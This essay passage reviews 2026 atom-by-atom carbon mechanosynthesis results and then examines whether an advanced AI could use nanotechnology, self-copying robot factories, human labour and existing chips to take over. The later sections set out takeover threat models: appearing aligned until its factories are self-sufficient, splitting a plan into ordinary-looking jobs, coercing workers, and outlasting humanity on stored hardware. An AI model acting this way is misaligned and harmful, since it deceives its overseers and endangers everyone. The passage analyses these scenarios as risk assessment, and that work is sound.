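The tip made results hard to repeat. An experimenter who sharpens a metal probe and presses it against a surface does not know how the last few atoms are arranged, and they change from one contact to the next. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got round this by putting the workpiece on the probe and the tools on the surface below it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a probe that ends in a flat terrace of crystalline silicon tens of nanometres across. Molecules standing upright on the surface serve as the sharp tips. Each has three legs that attach to the surface, a rigid cage for a body and a reactive group on top. As the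 probe passes over a molecule, the molecule produces an image of the probe's flat end and can then react with a chosen atom there.

In their first demonstration, the researchers set the voltage to zero, brought a molecule up to a specific hydrogen atom on the probe, and pulled the molecule back. The hydrogen came away with it in 27 of 28 trials.

### The 2026 experiments

Removing hydrogen only takes atoms away, but in May 2026 the company reported that it could add carbon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Freitas and Merkle are among the paper's 47 authors. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the work.

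The experiment runs at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, on hydrogen-coated silicon. Voltage pulses first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chosen site, leaving two silicon atoms each ready to form a bond. The tool molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom, which a higher voltage strips off. With the voltage at zero, the probe approaches the tool and withdraws repeatedly, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, and the researchers take an image after every attempt. At some depth the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the probe pulls away, a bond breaks, nearly always the one between the carbon pair and the germanium atom at the top of the tool's cage. The pair stays on the silicon and folds over to bond with the second silicon atom.

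Each transfer uses up its tool, so the researchers move to a fresh molecule for the next one. By repeating the cycle nine times they drew an X of 18 carbon atoms, their largest pattern. They also placed a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbons, and built two such chains side by side in four steps:

| Step | Intended result | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
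| 2 | A second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| 3 | One pair extended to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| 4 | The other pair extended as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from June (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much these yields depend on preparing the surface. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent. In many other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, so the researchers designed a new tool to do that. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind. The researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pattern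 about ten atoms in size. When one attempt left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they went back and picked it up.

The results partly support both Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had said that pushing two molecules together would mostly give the wrong reaction, and on bare silicon it did so nearly half the time. Drexler had said that the engineer should then change the conditions, and doing so raised the yield to 93 per cent. The machinery moved in a straight line, in a vacuum, without enzymes or liquid, so a blanket denial that mechanical positioning can do precise chemistry is no longer tenable. Smalley's "very, very short list" holds up better, since the company has shown only that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and attach a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair.

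The experiments also partly meet Jones's sixth challenge by achieving the mechanosynthetic step that Freitas was aiming for, but they do little to address the other five. Thermal displacement depends on temperature divided by stiffness, so cooling an arm from room temperature to 4 kelvin steadies it as much as making it 75 times stiffer would. Cooling it to 77 kelvin is equivalent to making it only about four times stiffer, so the silicon result is more encouraging on this point. Nothing in either experiment has to turn, slide or run a motor.

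### From eighteen atoms to a million

Even a high yield per step gives a low yield for an object that takes many steps. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the product, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is 0.93ⁿ. For nine steps, as in the X, that is 52 per cent. For 100 steps it is 0.07 per cent, or about once in 1,400 tries. The true rate is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first step runs from 89 to 96 per cent, which puts the odds for 100 steps anywhere between one in 60 and one in 115,000.

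Drexler's assembler was to have about a million atoms, and he had promised Smalley the reliability of a computer switch. Placing the atoms in pairs would take 500,000 steps. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require an error rate of about 1.4 in a million, about 50,000 times lower than CBN's.

The formula does not account for error repair. Cells repair their errors, and CBN's researchers see the result of each step before they take the next, so they can spot a mistake immediately. They made a first repair when they picked up the loose silicon atom. They have not yet shown a similar repair for a misplaced carbon pair, but if they could undo most mistakes, the odds of success would no longer fall so sharply as the sequence of steps gets longer.

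Better yields alone would not produce a machine part. Every carbon atom in these patterns has two neighbours, whereas a carbon atom inside a diamond has four, and no structure rises above the silicon by more than the height of a short chain. To build a solid block, researchers would have to bond new atoms to the sides and tops of earlier ones, and nobody can prepare those sites with the same simple pattern of missing hydrogens.

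Speed is a separate problem. A probe works with one molecule at a time, and each molecule can be used only once. At one carbon pair an hour, placing a million atoms would take 57 years. Drexler's design calls for tools that the machine recharges and reuses, at a million operations a second, with many arms working at once.

Self-copying is even further away. The carbon patterns do nothing, and the apparatus that makes them consists of a cryogenic microscope, a vacuum chamber and molecules supplied by a team of chemists. Its silicon probes start out as pyramids about 0.2 millimetres tall, which the company makes by photolithography and etching, according to Barrera and colleagues.

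## Whether the record limits what an advanced AI could do

The laboratory record shows what a few small groups achieved with little money. An advanced AI could run as many skilled workers as its computers could support, so a shortage of people willing to try would not hold it back. Slow experiments or a flaw in the whole design might still limit it.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* material, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes it only two and a half times faster overall. More generally, if a fraction *f* of a project's time goes to work that nobody can speed up, extra thinking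 cannot speed up the whole project by more than a factor of 1/*f*.

One sceptic guesses that AI would speed up the development of nanotechnology by at most about ten times. This assumes that *f*, the share of the original time taken by laboratory work that nobody can shorten, is about a tenth. Some experiments need the product of an earlier one. Microscopes that image single atoms work slowly because even slight vibration spoils the picture. The first molecular machines would probably break down often, so engineers would have to build several generations. A tenfold gain would cut thirty years of research to three. Finishing in ten days would require *f* to be less than a thousandth.

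Yudkowsky and Soares expect *f* to shrink, because a very fast thinker would notice that it was waiting for results and try to shorten the wait. It could get more out of existing data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They point to the Human Genome Project, which used better methods to map most of the genome in its final two years and finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. They also cite Einstein's theory of general relativity, which astronomers first tested on new data in 1919. Careful physicists already had good reason to believe the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

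The Einstein example doesn't carry over very well to mechanosynthesis. Einstein had to find a law that fitted a few precise measurements, whereas people who work on mechanosynthesis already have the law, quantum mechanics. Their difficulty is that working out its consequences for a large group of atoms takes a lot of computation, and they often don't know exactly how the atoms are arranged to begin with. In the 2026 experiments, the same carbon tool was much less reliable on bare silicon than on hydrogen-coated silicon. An AI that could have predicted this difference would have saved a lot of microscope time, but one that couldn't would have needed roughly the same hundreds of trials.

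AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that it can find long, original chains of reasoning that experts missed for decades. Designing a molecular machine takes the same kind of reasoning. But a computer can check every step of a proof, while a simulation of a new machine is only reliable to the extent that it matches the behavior of real atoms. An exchange in the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket, which a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people would design very quickly, but which somebody would still have to build and test. The mathematical results suggest that the thinking part of the work could be short, but they provide little evidence about *f*.

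Richard Jones raises a different doubt in Soft Machines. He writes that if politics alone had held up molecular manufacturing, it might be plausible that AI would soon deliver it. But if the real trouble is that Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help". This is a good objection to the expectation that AI will build the machines in *Nanosystems* as Drexler designed them, but a weaker one to the general worry that an AI could use nanotechnology to take over, since the AI could switch to the principles that Jones prefers.

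Neither side has a detailed estimate. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI says that almost nobody has tried to work out how long AI would need to develop a particular technology. It proposes assuming a specific number of AI workers, with a given speed and equipment, and then working through the engineering. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, but smarter ones might succeed even if the expert-level AIs failed. Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this kind, which is about solar power.

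### Starting from proteins

The first step in Drexler's 1981 plan was designing proteins, which remained very hard for most of the next forty years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, so a designer must find a sequence that folds into the right one. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence, and newer programs propose sequences for shapes that don't exist in nature. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article for his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler argues that these tools have reopened the path.

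Designed proteins already have practical uses, such as in a Covid vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. That year, researchers at the University of Washington also reported protein rings that fit around protein axles, although no motor turned them. Drexler's path needs a device that can bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, which is more difficult. He writes that the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after the proteins. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and the pace to depend on AI.

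Drexler also thinks the prospects for nanotechnology matter less than they might seem to, because advances in robotics, production and automated research will have broadly similar implications.

Yudkowsky and Soares also start from proteins in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They describe an alga as a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things. In bone, for example, they guide calcium and phosphorus into a hard mineral. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that it is "almost certainly possible" for genes to encode tiny arms that move individual atoms and build with stronger materials.

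They say no living thing has such an arm because evolution works in small steps and half an arm is useless. Drexler explained the lack of diamond fibre in much the same way. If a feature needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. An engineer can put in all five at once. So the absence of these arms in nature is poor evidence that they can't exist.

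It is not evidence that they can, though, and the example of bone does not justify "almost certainly". Proteins in bone provide a framework on which mineral crystallises, but they do not position each atom. The carbon placements of 2026 also depended on exposed silicon atoms, which react readily with water, and proteins normally work in water. Jones's question about how to get from wet machinery to dry is still open.

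An AI might not need the dry machinery. Jones notes that two approaches closer to biology have at least reached working demonstrations: the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and the structures that Ned Seeman's field builds from DNA. Cannell's argument about efficiency also suggests that the best replicator would resemble a cell. Such replicators could supply materials and perhaps fuel without a fab, but they would not supply processors. A reader who replied to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* saw no obvious way to make graphics chips with synthetic biology. Brains are computers grown from cells, but current AI systems don't run on them, and an AI that grew a brain would have to make sure it shared the AI's goals.

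### Factories that copy themselves

Robots could replace human labour without any new chemistry. Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, gives a figure of about five weeks for a robot factory to copy itself. He describes a metal shed, one metre on each side, that holds a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a mill and other machine tools, all controlled by an AI in a distant data centre. Someone would feed in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the shed would build another shed.

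Feynman estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop, and one professional machinist agreed with him. He then makes three adjustments. Tools at a fifth of normal size work five times faster, a machine that never sleeps gets four times as much done, and clumsiness doubles the time:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

Ten doublings a year would turn one shed into a thousand in the first year and a billion by the end of the third. But each shed uses three kilowatts, so a billion would draw three terawatts, close to the world's present average electricity consumption. Feynman wants the sheds to build windmills and steel mills, but he hasn't worked out the details. Each new shed would also need a kilogram of parts that the sheds couldn't make, including all its electronics, so a billion sheds would need a million tonnes of parts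 from ordinary industry.

The year of machinist's time may also be too low. Another reply to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* puts it at about five years, not counting electronics and some other difficult parts. With that figure and Feynman's other adjustments, the doubling time would be six months, and reaching a billion sheds would take fifteen years.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, looks at whole industries and estimates a longer doubling time than either of these. American manufacturing takes about two years to produce goods worth as much as its own buildings and machines. Forethought expects factories that run day and night under very capable AI management to shorten the first doubling to about a year. Later doublings would be faster as robots became cheaper to make. To estimate the eventual limit, Forethought uses animals as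 a comparison. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence, since nobody knows whether machines would follow the same pattern.

Machines that have to supply more of their own needs would take longer to copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that a 443-ton space probe designed by Freitas would take almost 54 years. Feynman's shed is quick partly because existing industry does the hardest work for it.

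Growth could start from a much larger base than one shed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy in months. But in a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Lee said it would take ten to twenty years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. He had seen simple delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later they weren't, even though their spread had required no obvious breakthrough.

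Even on the fast estimates, robot factories would double more slowly than the hourly rate Yudkowsky describes, and people would see them. That visibility offers limited protection, because companies and governments want robot factories and would pay for them. The reader who doubted that biology could make chips expected that an AI dependent on a robot supply chain would seem well aligned, befriend everyone and promote the benefits of automation. In that scenario, people would learn its real goals only once the factories could run without human help.

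### Working through people

An AI can also get work done by hiring, persuading or threatening people. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before robot factories, because it depends on better thinking rather than better machines. AI could coach each worker through a phone or camera and reorganise firms, while former office workers moved into manual jobs. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Forethought is describing an economic boom, but a misaligned AI could direct people in the same way.

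Yudkowsky and Soares guess in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* (If Anyone Builds It) that an AI could rely on human computers, factories and laboratories until it developed something better. *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) makes its argument without assuming superintelligence. It compares a large number of human-level AIs to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

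The sceptic's best reply is that people can refuse to do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks AI could run a society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that the workers would put up with it. He may be right if the workers know who is giving the orders. But an employee at a chip supplier seldom knows what the final customer intends, and an AI could divide its plan into jobs that all look ordinary.

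A biological attack would not require nanotechnology either, but Yudkowsky has pointed out that an AI still relying on people to run its computers would have little reason to kill them.

### How long existing chips would last

If an AI killed everyone while its hardware still depended on human industry, electricity would fail first. Most power stations would stop within days or weeks without operators and fuel, so the AI would need robots to connect processors to solar panels and batteries. A seven-kilowatt rooftop array in a moderately sunny place averages about one kilowatt over the year, enough to run one Nvidia H100, a common AI processor that draws up to 700 watts.

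The chips themselves could last much longer. If they fail at random after an average life of *L* years, and the AI can manage with a fraction *m* of its original stock, the stock lasts for

*L* × ln(1/*m*) years.

If chips last ten years on average and an AI needs only 1 per cent of them, the existing stock would be enough for 46 years. If they last five years and it needs 10 per cent, the stock would be enough for less than 12. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that an AI wouldn't need a working fab immediately.

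An AI would probably run out of robots before it ran out of chips. Cotra said in the Asterisk debate that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these were not yet very useful. Lee worried about robots that go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. A stock of chips is no help to an AI without robots to keep them powered, so today's robots could not sustain it.

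With better robots, the AI would have until its existing chips wore out to rebuild chipmaking. It would not have to copy the most advanced fabs, because older designs need simpler equipment and an electron beam can draw a circuit directly on the wafer without an EUV machine. Electron-beam writing is far too slow for a company that has to sell chips cheaply, but an AI that didn't need to sell them might accept the delay. However, chips with larger features would use more electricity for the same work, and the AI would still need mines, pure chemicals and machine tools.

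An advanced AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings keep a particular machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first point matters because it means the chip industry may remove the obstacle itself.

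An AI that depends on fabs also depends on people at present, which gives it a strong reason not to kill them. This dependence gives much less protection against an AI that wants control, because such an AI could take over by gaining lasting power over governments and companies while engineers kept running the existing fabs.

The protection also weakens as automation advances. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AI could survive and grow without people within five to ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Cotra would like someone to count the people still needed at each stage of the supply chain and repeat the count as the machines improve.
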